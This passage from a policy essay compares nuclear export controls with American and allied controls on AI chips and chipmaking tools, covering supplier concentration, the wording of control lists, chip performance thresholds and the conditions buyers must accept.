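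The word "worldwide" may be wrong, because the range may leave out NSG countries. Sastry and colleagues took the range from *Nuclear Safeguards, Security, and Nonproliferation* (2019), a textbook edited by James Doyle, and did not explain how the count was made. The range most likely comes from the chapter on clandestine procurement networks by Ian Stewart, who later wrote a history of the London talks. Stewart had worked at King's College London on Project Alpha, which helped companies avoid supplying weapons programmes. The college's *Commercial producers of NSG controlled dual-use goods* (2016) estimates how many firms make each of a selection of listed goods, but only in countries outside the NSG.

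Nobody has shown that the range of 6 to 59 comes from that table, but the subject and the probable author both fit. If it does, the range leaves out every American, German and Japanese manufacturer, and every Chinese one too, since China joined the NSG in 2004. The worldwide numbers would then be higher, and the contrast with chips would be greater than these writers thought.

*Engaging Industry in Supporting Self Regulation* (Hund and Weise, 2016), from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, estimates that the United States alone likely has thousands of manufacturers of sensitive dual-use goods. That total covers the missile, chemical and biological control lists as well as the nuclear one, and it adds up all the items, so it doesn't contradict a maximum of 59 for any single item. The number of firms makes them hard for government officials to reach, and many don't think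 of themselves as part of a nuclear supply chain.

A count of manufacturers also misses some sellers. For *Summary of FY13 Industry Interviews*, Hund, Kurzrok and colleagues (2013) approached 57 American firms that dealt in NSG-listed goods and got 13 interviews. Some of the firms turned out to be distributors. One interviewee said that many sales leads come through distributors or the web, so the sales staff may not know whom they are dealing with. Used goods are another source, and *Understanding the Impact of the Secondary Market on Proliferation* (Sayre and Gray, 2019) found that buyers were becoming more willing to consider them. A count also gives a workshop the same weight as a multinational. Trade data avoid that problem, and *Nuclear Trade Atlas 2016–2020* (Versino, Heine and colleagues, 2023) maps nuclear-related trade by commodity and country.

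The "one to three" on the chip side similarly leaves out dealers in second-hand tools and the many makers of pumps, valves and other parts that a rival toolmaker could buy. It also leaves out Chinese firms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor, but concedes that China has an emerging supply chain of its own that produces some notable AI chips.

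Even with better numbers, the comparison would be unreliable because it sets the part of the nuclear trade with the most suppliers against the part of the chip trade with the fewest.

Belfield concludes that the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the one for fissile material, but the nuclear goods counted are things like carbon fibre and corrosion-resistant valves. A fair comparison would match the valves with the vacuum pumps inside an etching tool, and an EUV machine with the plants that produce fissile material, which have very few sellers. On that basis, the chip trade is still more concentrated at its narrowest point, but by much less than 1 to 59.

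### Owners, orders and customers

Governments own most of the large nuclear sellers. Rosatom and CNNC are state companies, the French state has owned all of EDF since 2023, and KHNP belongs to a utility majority-owned by the South Korean state. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco. A government can tell a company it owns to give up a sale, and can absorb the loss. But it can also use sales to gain influence abroad, as Russia does when it lends Egypt and Bangladesh most of the price of their reactors. That gives it a reason to be lenient with the customer.

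Chip suppliers are mostly listed companies with high profit margins, and their managers have a strong incentive to sell whatever the law allows. After the first broad American chip controls, Nvidia kept selling China slightly slower processors. According to CSIS (2025), the American licensing agency judged that these gave "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. Although a Japanese state-backed fund bought JSR in 2024 and the American government took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel in 2025, most governments in this trade have to restrain their companies through licensing law, as West Germany did in the 1970s.

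Reactors and chips are also sold differently. Suppliers sign only a few reactor export contracts in a typical year, and each takes years to negotiate, so governments have time to consult about a troubling one. Accelerators sell in the millions, often through server makers and resellers, so officials can't discuss each shipment with their counterparts abroad and need a rule that a company's own export staff can apply. EUV machines are closer to reactors, because ASML ships only a few dozen a year, at roughly $200 million or more each, and a minister can follow every sale.

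Repeat orders give chip suppliers some leverage that nuclear suppliers lack. Belfield points out that accelerators go out of date within a few years, so a buyer who wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying. A reprocessing plant, by contrast, still works if the supplier later regrets the sale. Chipmaking tools are in between. A factory can produce chips for many years after the tools are delivered, but it needs spare parts, service engineers and constant adjustment, which the supplier's government can cut off.

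The biggest difference may be how much the refused customers can spend. Most of the states that could not meet the NSG's conditions had little to spend on reactors, with India the main exception. China bought about two-fifths of the world's chipmaking tools in 2024, so toolmakers have far more to lose from refusing to sell to it than most reactor vendors had from refusing their customers.

### Whose parts are in the machine

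Reactor vendors sell substitutes, so refusing to supply a buyer works only if every vendor refuses. Many chipmaking tools are complements, and a factory needs every kind, so a refusal by one country can be enough.

Suppose that four governments each refuse a buyer nine times in ten, independently of one another. If they supply substitutes, the buyer is blocked only when all four refuse, which happens about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). If each is the only source of a different essential tool, the buyer needs all four to approve, which happens once in 10,000 times. Real governments watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, but the difference would still be large.

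The same logic applies inside a single machine. ASML assembles its EUV machines in the Netherlands. The light source comes from its subsidiary in San Diego, the mirrors from Zeiss in Germany, and the powerful laser that drives the light source from another German firm, Trumpf. All of these parts are essential, but they give the three governments very different powers:

- The Netherlands issues or refuses the export licence for the finished machine.
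- The United States can restrict the parts it sends to ASML. It can also claim control over the finished machine. Its rules generally cover a foreign product bound for China if controlled American content exceeds a quarter of the value, and the foreign direct product rule can apply below that share.
- Germany has much less legal power than its parts suggest. EU law lets companies ship most dual-use goods between member states without a licence, so German officials have no routine way to stop Zeiss from delivering mirrors to ASML. They can refuse licences for mirrors that leave the EU.

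Japan doesn't supply a major part of the EUV machine, but it has a kind of veto because a delivered machine would be of little use without Japanese equipment and photoresist. Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the equipment that coats and develops wafers alongside EUV machines, and Lasertec is the only company that sells tools for inspecting EUV masks (the plates that carry the pattern) with EUV light.

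The United States also has influence over the supply of chips, because foundries in Taiwan and memory makers in South Korea use American tools. In 2020 it applied its foreign direct product rule to chips made for the Chinese company Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei. China tried the same method in October 2025, when it announced that some foreign goods, including chips and chipmaking tools, would need a Chinese licence if they contained as little as 0.1 per cent of Chinese rare earths by value. It suspended the rule the following month.

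A few nuclear exports also depend on another country's technology. South Korea's export reactor is based on an American design, and Westinghouse sued in 2022, arguing that Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power could not sell it abroad without American permission. The two companies settled in January 2025.

Using such a veto weakens it. Sastry and colleagues warn that American chip controls encourage others to build an advanced supply chain without American inputs. ASML would need years to replace the San Diego light source, but less time to replace a simpler American part. A government that wants to keep its veto therefore has to rely mostly on persuading the assembling country, and threaten to use the veto only when persuasion fails.

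### Which layers need a group

A supplier regime for EUV machines would have no undercutting to prevent, because a buyer that the Netherlands refuses has no other seller. The outcome depends on whether the Dutch government will keep refusing while the country's largest technology company loses sales. Allies can pressure the government or compensate it.

Accelerator design is similar because its three large sellers are all American. Taiwan could also stop most of these chips, since TSMC makes them, but the United States can refuse a licence without Taiwan's agreement. The competition that should concern the United States comes from Chinese designers, who would be outside the group anyway.

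Deposition, etching and inspection tools most resemble the nuclear trade of the 1970s, because a buyer refused by one country can turn to another. If the United States blocks the sale of a Lam Research etching tool, the buyer can try Tokyo Electron, and American firms will complain that they lost the order without keeping the buyer from getting a tool. The United States, Japan and, for some deposition tools, the Netherlands therefore have to keep to the same terms. The Netherlands and Japan have to do the same for immersion DUV machines, South Korea and the United States for high-bandwidth memory, and Taiwan, South Korea and the United States for leading-edge manufacturing. Belfield counts these five countries, the United States and four of its allies or partners, as the ones that matter, but no single layer of the supply chain needs all five to agree.

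Older chips, common materials and the parts inside the tools are more like the goods on the NSG's dual-use list. Many companies make them, including Chinese ones, so five governments could not deny them to a determined buyer. The governments could at most make each purchase slower and more expensive.

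## How a control list is written and kept current

Governments that agree to withhold a good have to describe it precisely enough that licensing officers in The Hague and Tokyo would make the same decision about the same shipment. Nuclear exporters define some goods by what they were designed for and others by how well they perform. American chip rules mostly use performance. A proposal in Congress would add a test for chipmaking tools based on whether China can already make them.

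### Goods designed for nuclear use

The Zangger Committee took the central phrase of its trigger list, "especially designed or prepared", from the NPT. The list itself covers enrichment in a single line, on isotope separation plants and the equipment especially designed or prepared for them. That line is too general for a customs officer to apply, because a centrifuge plant contains thousands of valves, motors and lengths of pipe, and the seller of any one of them could sincerely call it an ordinary industrial part. The committee therefore attached an annex that names and describes each controlled part.

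The current annex is in the IAEA's *Communication dated 13 November 2025 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2025). Its entry on gas centrifuges first describes the whole machine, a thin-walled upright cylinder 75 to 650 mm across that spins in a vacuum with a rim speed of around 300 metres per second or more, and then lists the parts. A rotor tube is on the list if the maker designed or prepared it for a centrifuge, its diameter is within that range, its walls are no more than 12 mm thick, and it is made of one of a few strong, light materials. Bearings, motor parts, housings and the small scoops that draw off the gas have their own paragraphs. According to the annex, some of the parts that don't rotate are easy to make from common materials, but a plant needs so many of them that a large order can indicate what the buyer is building.

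Members wrote this entry over several decades, according to the committee's working paper for the 2026 NPT review conference, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints. In December 1978 they added a few specific items of enrichment equipment. In February 1984 they added detail on centrifuges to catch up with a decade of technical progress, and in April 1994 they expanded the enrichment section more than ever before. In 2008 they added valves for centrifuge plants. The committee calls these changes clarifications. The treaty already covered all equipment especially designed for the purpose, so in theory members were only spelling out obligations they already had.

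The entries for reactors also grew stricter. British officials had kept reactor coolant pumps off the list in the 1970s, and the IAEA's *Communications Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1990) listed only pumps for liquid metal, which few reactors use as coolant. Members rewrote the entry in 1994, and it now includes pumps for water-cooled reactors, the common kind. In 1990 a supplier could ship a buyer up to 500 kg of zirconium tubes in a year before the rules applied, and the limit is now 10 kg.

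Members can also remove items from the list. In November 2025 they deleted infrared analysers, which heavy-water plants use to monitor their product, because nobody especially designs them for such plants. They also confirmed that the list covers heavy water only if it is for use in a reactor. In both cases members applied the test of nuclear purpose, regardless of who else could supply the goods.

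The committee published this version as INFCIRC/209/Rev.6. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) keeps a nearly identical trigger list but adds technology, such as the design drawings for a plant. According to the NSG's slides for the 2026 review conference, the IAEA published the current version of the NSG list, INFCIRC/254/Rev.15/Part 1, on 21 April 2026.

### Iraq and the dual-use list

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium in at least two ways. One used large magnets to separate the isotopes, and Iraqi engineers built much of the equipment themselves from ordinary industrial goods. Another used centrifuges, for which Iraq had bought about 100 tonnes of maraging steel, a very strong alloy, and German machines that roll a thick metal cylinder into a thin tube. Iraq also bought machine tools in Europe, and German engineers sold it centrifuge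 designs.

A trigger list could not have stopped most of this trade, because steel and lathes are not "especially designed" for nuclear work. NSG members responded in 1992 with the dual-use list. In the IAEA circular of May 2026, they describe the trigger list as "illustrative" and the dual-use list as "definitive". A centrifuge part can therefore fall under the trigger list even if the annex doesn't mention it, while the dual-use list covers only items that meet its figures. Members are supposed to include only goods that are both significant for a weapons programme and practical to control on the dual-use list.

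The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) show how an entry works. Maraging steel, which manufacturers use for aircraft landing gear, tooling and fencing blades, is on the list if it is "capable of" a tensile strength of 1,950 megapascals or more at 20 °C, roughly four times that of ordinary structural steel. The steel stays fairly soft until the user heats it for some hours, so without the words "capable of", an exporter could avoid the control by shipping it soft and leaving the hardening to the buyer. Pieces 75 mm or less in every direction are exempt, presumably because 75 mm is also the smallest rotor diameter on the trigger list.

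Frequency changers convert mains electricity, which alternates at 50 or 60 hertz, to another frequency so that a motor can run at a chosen speed. They are on the dual-use list if they meet all of these conditions:

- an output of 40 volt-amperes or more, in several phases;
- an operating frequency of 600 hertz or more;
- frequency control better than 0.2 per cent.

The 600 hertz figure makes sense for centrifuges. At 600 turns a second, a rotor 16 centimetres across has a rim speed of about 300 metres per second (π × 0.16 × 600), the minimum in the trigger list's description of a centrifuge.

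The trigger list and the dual-use list both cover frequency changers with an output of 600 hertz or more and frequency control better than 0.2 per cent. Which list applies depends on what the maker designed the unit for. If it was designed to drive centrifuge motors, it falls under the trigger list and the buyer needs safeguards. An identical unit designed for a textile mill is a dual-use item, so officials have to judge the buyer.

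Buyers can also use a published threshold to choose equipment that falls just below it. A frequency changer that stops at 590 hertz is off the list, and the only safeguard is the catch-all rule for suspicious buyers. NSG members have addressed one such workaround by also listing software that unlocks the full performance of a unit whose maker had limited it. They have also exempted some harmless goods, such as induction furnaces for processing semiconductor wafers.

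### Measuring a chip

American chip controls work like the dual-use list. Under rules the Commerce Department issued in October 2023, whether an AI chip needs a licence for export to China depends mainly on two numbers. Total processing performance (TPP) is how many trillion operations the chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, excluding any parts that use older kinds of transistor.

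Bit length is how many binary digits the chip uses for each number. A chip can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying its speed by the bit length gives a similar score whichever format the manufacturer advertises. If the scores differ, the highest one counts. The department counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, as manufacturers do. It ignores the higher speeds manufacturers quote for calculations in which many numbers are zero.

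Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020, can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 826 square millimetres of silicon:

- TPP = 312 × 16 = 4,992
- performance density = 4,992 ÷ 826 ≈ 6.04

The strictest category covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The A100 exceeds the 4,800 limit by 4 per cent and the density limit by 2 per cent, so officials evidently set both limits just below its values.

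The density limit is meant to stop buyers from wiring together many small chips to avoid the TPP limit. If Nvidia cut the A100 design in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, below the 4,800 threshold, but it would still need a licence because its density would be unchanged at 6.04. A quarter of an A100 would not need one, because its TPP would be only 1,248. The department apparently judged that a system built from so many small chips would be too slow and use too much power.

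A lower category catches chips that are weaker or less dense but still useful in a data centre. It covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20, a chip for China, to fall below these thresholds. It does 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second on 814 square millimetres, which gives a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.91. The formula does not include memory speed, which matters a great deal when a company runs a finished model for its users. The H20 moves data to and from its memory about twice as fast as the A100. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 anyway.

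Nvidia had done much the same with the first version of the rule. In October 2022 the department required a licence only if a chip reached a performance score of 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia cut the A100's connection speed to 400 gigabytes per second and sold it in China as the A800. The 2023 revision dropped the connection speed test. Each time, Nvidia released a compliant design in less than a year, and officials took a year or more to respond.

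In January 2026 the department added new thresholds that determine how officials treat applications to export chips to China. Officials now consider an application case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, qualifies. The old thresholds did not change, so the 4,800 threshold still determines whether a company has to apply.

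### Measuring a lithography machine

Control lists specify lithography machines by the light they use, how fine a pattern they can print and how accurately they line up one layer with another. Any machine with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm is on the list, which takes care of EUV. Immersion DUV machines use light of exactly 193 nm, so they need a finer test. The usual one is the "minimum resolvable feature size":

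feature size = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and the best immersion machines reach 1.35. K is a constant that represents how skillfully the chipmaker uses the machine. The list covers a machine if the result is 45 nm or less.

The result depends heavily on K. The Wassenaar list used 0.35, which gives 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nm, for the best immersion machine. This was above the 45 nm threshold, so even that machine was exempt. In October 2023 the United States changed K to 0.25 in its own rules, leaving the threshold and the wavelength as they were. The change lowered the same machine's result to about 36 nm and brought a whole class of machines under the definition.

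That would have included many older machines, so the department added a limit on overlay, the error in placing a new pattern on top of one that the same machine printed earlier. A factory without EUV relies on repeated exposures, and misalignment between them ruins the result. The main American entry covers immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nm or less, which includes ASML's NXT:2000i, at 1.4 nm, but not its older NXT:1980Di, at 1.6 nm. A separate entry with narrower effect covers machines between 1.5 and 2.4 nm.

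An overlay limit makes advanced chip production more expensive but does not prevent it, unlike a limit on the strength of centrifuge rotors, which break if they are too weak. Chinese factories have used machines like the 1980Di to make 7 nm chips, though with more waste than a better machine would produce.

### Listing what China cannot make

In June 2026 Baumgartner (2026), a member of the House of Representatives, offered the text of the MATCH Act in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The bill aims to bring allied controls on chipmaking tools into line with American ones. American agencies would identify "key chokepoint" equipment every year for five years. A tool or component would qualify if the agencies found that no country of concern makes it in high volume and with capabilities comparable to what American and allied companies sell. The countries of concern are China, Iran, North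 Korea and Russia, and the Secretary of State could designate others. In practice the test mainly concerns China, the only one of the four with a substantial toolmaking industry.

The test requires both high volume and comparable capability, so a Chinese laboratory that builds one working prototype would not meet it, nor would a Chinese company that ships hundreds of inferior machines. The amendment doesn't define "high volume" or "comparable", and calls for the agencies to work out how they would decide what qualifies.

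Under a test of nuclear purpose, a centrifuge rotor is on the trigger list because it is used to enrich uranium, and it stays there however many countries learn to make one. Pakistan and Iran have both built centrifuges for decades, and suppliers never took that as a reason to sell rotors freely. A chokepoint tool's listing depends on the state of Chinese industry in a given year, so the tool could come off the list without any change to its design. The buyer's intended product is also irrelevant to the chokepoint test, so a tool that prints chips for cars can qualify as easily as one that prints AI accelerators.

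Applying the nuclear test requires an engineer to understand the item, but to apply the chokepoint test, officials have to know how many machines a Chinese company ships, how often they break down and how many good chips they produce. Western toolmakers often know this best because they compete with the Chinese companies for orders, but they also gain if officials conclude that a Chinese machine is just as good and lift the control. The amendment would let companies submit this information confidentially, which would make it harder for anyone outside government to challenge.

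NSG members consider availability to some extent. According to a briefing by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, the group's technical experts discuss removing items that have become too widely available to control. But they are asking whether a control can still work against anyone, and one more manufacturer in a country that already has nuclear weapons would hardly affect the answer.

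The United States has already removed a tool from its control list for the reason the amendment proposes. In 2015 the Commerce Department lifted a control on one kind of etching machine after finding that the Chinese company AMEC made comparable machines in sufficient quantity. That was reasonable at the time, because the control cost American companies sales without keeping such machines out of Chinese factories.

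Export controls can become obsolete because they help foreign toolmakers improve. A Chinese factory that can't buy an American etching tool has to try a Chinese one. Its purchase gives the Chinese toolmaker money and what a new toolmaker needs most, months of trial and error on a real production line. If the tool becomes good enough, the item no longer qualifies as a chokepoint and would come off the control list, and members of the supplier regime would face a stronger competitor.

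As older tools drop off the list, new ones can take their place, because toolmakers keep introducing better machines. In October 2023 the Commerce Department put some etching tools back under control, with specifications suited to newer transistor designs. The list will grow or shrink depending on whether toolmakers in the supplier countries or their Chinese competitors improve faster. EUV machines are likely to stay on it longest, because a Chinese manufacturer would need comparable light sources and mirrors as well as the machine itself.

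Baumgartner's text would set a minimum for the list. Everything in the two main American categories of chipmaking and testing equipment on 1 January 2026 would count as a chokepoint, even if China can make it. So would immersion machines that can print features of 45 nm or less, regardless of overlay, which would bring in the 1980Di and older models. Agencies would also have to consider specific components, including lasers, optics and the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer in place. If they left one out, they would have to certify that the government had no information suggesting it qualified.

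This minimum list protects against officials who give up controls too quickly, but it undercuts the logic of the test. If a Chinese company mastered one of the listed tools in 2028, American and allied companies would still have to refuse sales until the law expired, five years after enactment, and the refusals would mostly benefit the Chinese company.

### How fast the lists age

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's technical experts draft changes to its control lists, and members approve them by consensus at the yearly plenary. The group then posts the update on its website, which it describes as preliminary. Every three years, it sends the accumulated changes to the IAEA for official publication. Each government chooses whether to act on the yearly update or wait for the official text.

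Some changes take years to enter national rules. *Export Regulations Revised to Reflect Nuclear Group Changes* describes one American rule that adopted changes from the plenaries of June 2019 and June 2022, so the older changes took more than three years to adopt. The EU combines the lists of several regimes, including the NSG and Wassenaar, in one annex. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of this Regulation* (2025) takes up about 250 pages of the EU's official journal. The Commission adopted it in September 2025 and published it in November.

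| List | What puts an item on it | Latest version | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zangger trigger list | Design for nuclear use | INFCIRC/209/Rev.6, November 2025 | Six since 1974, with smaller changes in between |
| NSG trigger list | Design for nuclear use, plus related technology | INFCIRC/254/Rev.15/Part 1, April 2026 | None from 1978 to 1992, now every three years |
| NSG dual-use list | Performance above a threshold | INFCIRC/254/Rev.13/Part 2, April 2026 | Twelve since the first version in 1992 |
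| American AI chip thresholds | TPP and performance density | October 2023, with later additions | Several between October 2022 and January 2026 |
| Proposed chokepoint list | No comparable high-volume production in a country of concern | Proposed in June 2026 | Yearly for five years |

The dual-use count starts from Rev.1 because VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material* dates the first revision of INFCIRC/254, and with it the first dual-use list, to 1992–1993.

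Nuclear control lists can be revised slowly because the physics doesn't change. A centrifuge still has to spin at hundreds of metres per second, and its steel has to withstand the stress. Most changes are small. In 2025, NSG members adjusted the temperature range for turboexpanders, a type of cooling turbine, and added helium to the entry. Even the thorough review of 2010 to 2013, after two decades of technical progress, produced only 54 amendments across both lists.

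Chip thresholds go out of date within a few years. The TPP threshold of 4,800 matched the best chip of 2020. Nvidia's B200, which reached customers around the end of 2024, has a TPP of about 36,000, roughly seven times as much. The threshold has also begun to cover consumer goods such as the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card with a TPP of about 5,300. Huawei's Ascend 910C exceeds it too, with a TPP of roughly 12,000, so refusing China a chip at 5,000 makes sense only as long as Huawei can't produce enough of its own.

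In the 1990s American officials controlled computer exports by theoretical speed, measured in millions of operations per second. Between 1996 and 2002 they raised the licensing threshold for civilian buyers in China from 7,000 to 190,000, because ordinary computers kept reaching it.

Officials can schedule some changes to a control list in advance. In January 2025 the Commerce Department told foundries to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled accelerator unless they can show otherwise. One way to show this is to have an approved packaging company confirm that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The department could set thresholds for total processing performance (TPP) to rise in the same way, although it would have to guess how fast Nvidia's and Huawei's chips will improve.

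The United States can revise its own thresholds at any time, and has done so several times. A group that needs everyone's consent would find that harder, and Wassenaar members have struggled to update their chip entries since Russia began blocking changes. But each time Washington moves a threshold, the Dutch and Japanese lists are out of date until those governments act, and in the meantime their companies can legally sell what American companies can't.

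## What a buyer must accept before delivery

A control list doesn't cover what the buyer must promise or who will check the promise, so nuclear exporters also have common conditions of supply, which they tightened in 1978, 1992 and 2011. Chip exporters have no common conditions, and the United States sets most of the terms alone. It changed them in January and November 2026.

The conditions on nuclear sales accumulated over time, as one example shows. Suppose a country without nuclear weapons has stayed out of the NPT, built a research reactor by itself, and now wants to import a large power reactor. The new reactor would leave roughly 200 kilograms of plutonium in its spent fuel every year, and the IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms may be enough for a bomb. The terms of the sale would depend on the year it was made.

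### The reactor in 1974

A member of the Zangger Committee would have imposed three conditions, which are in the two memoranda printed in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974):

- the buyer must not divert the nuclear material used or produced in the reactor to nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices";
- that material must be under IAEA safeguards;
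- the buyer must not re-export the reactor or its parts to another non-nuclear-weapon state outside the treaty unless that state also accepts safeguards.

The words about other explosive devices left no room for the defence India offered in 1974, that its explosion was peaceful.

The exporting government had to satisfy itself that safeguards would apply before it licensed a reactor export. For uranium, safeguards had to apply by the time the shipment arrived, though a country could buy up to 500 kilograms of natural uranium a year without them. The memoranda covered only buyers outside the NPT, because the treaty already required safeguards for its parties without nuclear weapons.

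The buyer could have met all three conditions without opening its research reactor, because they required only project safeguards, on the imported plant.

### The reactor in 1978

The London guidelines, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978), added a requirement for physical protection, which varies with the material. Fresh fuel for an ordinary power reactor, enriched to a few per cent, needs only a store with controlled access. Two kilograms of separated plutonium, or five kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more, need vetted staff and constant surveillance by guards who can call in armed help. The buyer's government provides the protection but must agree on the level with the supplier, and the two must also settle who is responsible for the goods in transit.

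None of this would have troubled the buyer much, and its research reactor would still have been exempt. Its chances of finding a seller might have depended on which country it asked. In letters attached to the guidelines, Poland and Czechoslovakia told the IAEA that they would supply only countries whose entire nuclear programme was under safeguards. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland wrote that they did not yet have the laws to apply the new rules on technology.

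Those rules concerned what the buyer might want next, such as an enrichment plant to make its own fuel. If a supplier did sell one despite the promised restraint, the buyer had to agree not to enrich uranium above 20 per cent, or pass the plant or its technology to anyone else, without the supplier's consent.

The rule on copied technology included a strong presumption of copying. Suppose the imported plant used centrifuges and started up in 1985. If the buyer started up another centrifuge plant before 2005, the suppliers would treat it as a copy and it would need safeguards, even if the buyer insisted that the design was its own. The suppliers therefore did not have to prove where a design came from, which would have been nearly impossible without access to the plant. But the presumption covered only plants of the same type. A buyer of centrifuges who later developed a different enrichment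 process could argue that the new process was not copied from the import.

### The reactor since 1992

In 1990 a committee of the NPT review conference recommended that suppliers require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities. NSG members adopted this at their Warsaw meeting in 1992, as the IAEA circular of May 2026 recounts. Our buyer could no longer keep its research reactor closed and import a power reactor. Under the version of the guidelines in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), the sale would go roughly as follows:

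1. The buyer brings into force an agreement with the IAEA that covers all nuclear material in its present and future peaceful activities. Inspectors can now visit the research reactor.
2. The buyer's government gives the seller's government formal assurances on explosive use and re-export. It also promises that if the IAEA agreement ever ends, it will accept a new one covering at least what the seller supplied and whatever the buyer made with it.
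3. The two governments agree on physical protection and transport. Where practicable, they also agree that the buyer will not reprocess the spent fuel without the seller's approval.
4. The seller's government decides whether it is satisfied that the sale would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. Members added this test in 1994, and a buyer can fail it after meeting every other condition.
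5. The seller delivers, and the IAEA inspects for as long as the agreement is in force. If the agency reports a serious breach, all members should consider suspending supplies.

Under the guidelines, the seller and buyer should also arrange other checks if the IAEA can no longer do its work. A buyer who refuses them should let the seller take the goods back. Returning the goods might work for fresh fuel, but it is hard to imagine for a reactor that has been running for ten years.

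The Nuclear Suppliers Group's full-scope safeguards condition exempts agreements made before 3 April 1992 and supplies essential to the safety of existing plants. The condition now matters mainly for Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, since members exempted India in 2008.

### An enrichment plant since 2011

From 1978 until 2011, the guidelines asked for "restraint" over enrichment and reprocessing plants but did not define it. In the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011), NSG members replaced this with a minimum standard. If the country that bought the reactor now wants to import an enrichment plant, it has to meet six criteria:

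- it is a party to the NPT and complies with it fully;
- the IAEA has no open case against it for a serious breach of safeguards;
- it follows the NSG guidelines itself and has reported to the UN Security Council that it has effective export controls;
- it has an agreement with the supplying government on peaceful use, permanent safeguards and re-export;
- it has committed itself to agreed standards of physical protection;
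- it has accepted international safety standards and conventions.

The buyer also needs an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors more information and access to more places than ordinary safeguards do. A regional inspection system can replace the protocol for now, which suits Argentina and Brazil because they inspect each other.

Even then, suppliers of established processes such as the centrifuge should avoid handing over the design and manufacturing know-how, and should sell on terms that prevent copying. The industry calls this a "black box" sale, in which the customer runs machines that it may not open. It is a better answer to copying than the 1978 rule was, because a buyer that never learns to make a centrifuge has less to copy. The supplier should also seek a legally binding promise that the plant will never enrich above 20 per cent, and if possible design the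 plant so that it can't.

### What chip buyers sign

The chip trade's closest equivalent to a nuclear assurance is the end-use statement, in which the buyer confirms in writing the use stated in the exporter's licence application. For licensed sales to China above a modest value, the exporter also needs a statement from the Chinese commerce ministry. American officials may later visit the buyer to check, if the ministry allows it.

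The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a form of advance approval for large buyers in 2024. A data centre operator applies once, describes its security and customers, and agrees to inspections and reports. If officials approve the application, the operator can receive chips without a licence for each shipment. The conditions apply to the company, though its home government may also have to give assurances.

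A few governments have negotiated terms for their companies. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed to align its national security rules with American ones and to protect American technology from diversion. It also promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as those it was building at home. That November, the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The security terms resemble the physical protection a nuclear buyer must provide. The nuclear guidelines have no counterpart to the investment promise. Under them, a buyer can't make up for missing safeguards by spending money in the supplier's country.

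### The country tiers of January 2025

The AI Diffusion rule, which BIS issued in the last days of the Biden administration, was the closest the United States came to a worldwide system. According to Hogan Lovells (2025), a law firm, it took effect on 13 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. The rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, but eased that requirement depending on which of three tiers the country was in.

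The top tier consisted of 18 close partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, whose companies could buy with few limits. The bottom tier, which included China and Russia, could not buy at all. The middle tier contained every other country, including India, Switzerland and Poland, a NATO ally.

Middle-tier countries could import chips up to a national cap of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure BIS uses in its chip thresholds. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap came to 50,000 of them (790 million ÷ 15,800). The news site 3DTested, in *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, lists three ways around it:

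- an organisation could buy up to 1,700 H100s without a licence, and these did not count towards the cap;
- a government that signed an agreement with the United States could raise its country's cap to 100,000;
- a company that met strict security requirements could become a "national validated end user" and buy up to 320,000.

The middle tier therefore worked somewhat like the nuclear system, because buyers who accepted more conditions could get more chips. But a country could not qualify for the top tier by meeting set conditions, because BIS published no criteria for membership. Poland, for example, had no equivalent of the NSG's six criteria to consult about what to change.

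BIS never enforced the tiers. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, it announced that it would rescind the rule, not enforce it in the meantime, and write a replacement later, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported. A year later it had not issued one. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the decision not to enforce was itself a rule that BIS should have sent to Congress. The office can't force BIS to enforce anything, so the finding mainly added to the confusion, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Nuclear buyers have faced nothing comparable. The full-scope safeguards condition has been in place for 34 years, and changing the guidelines requires every member's consent.

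### The rules in December 2026

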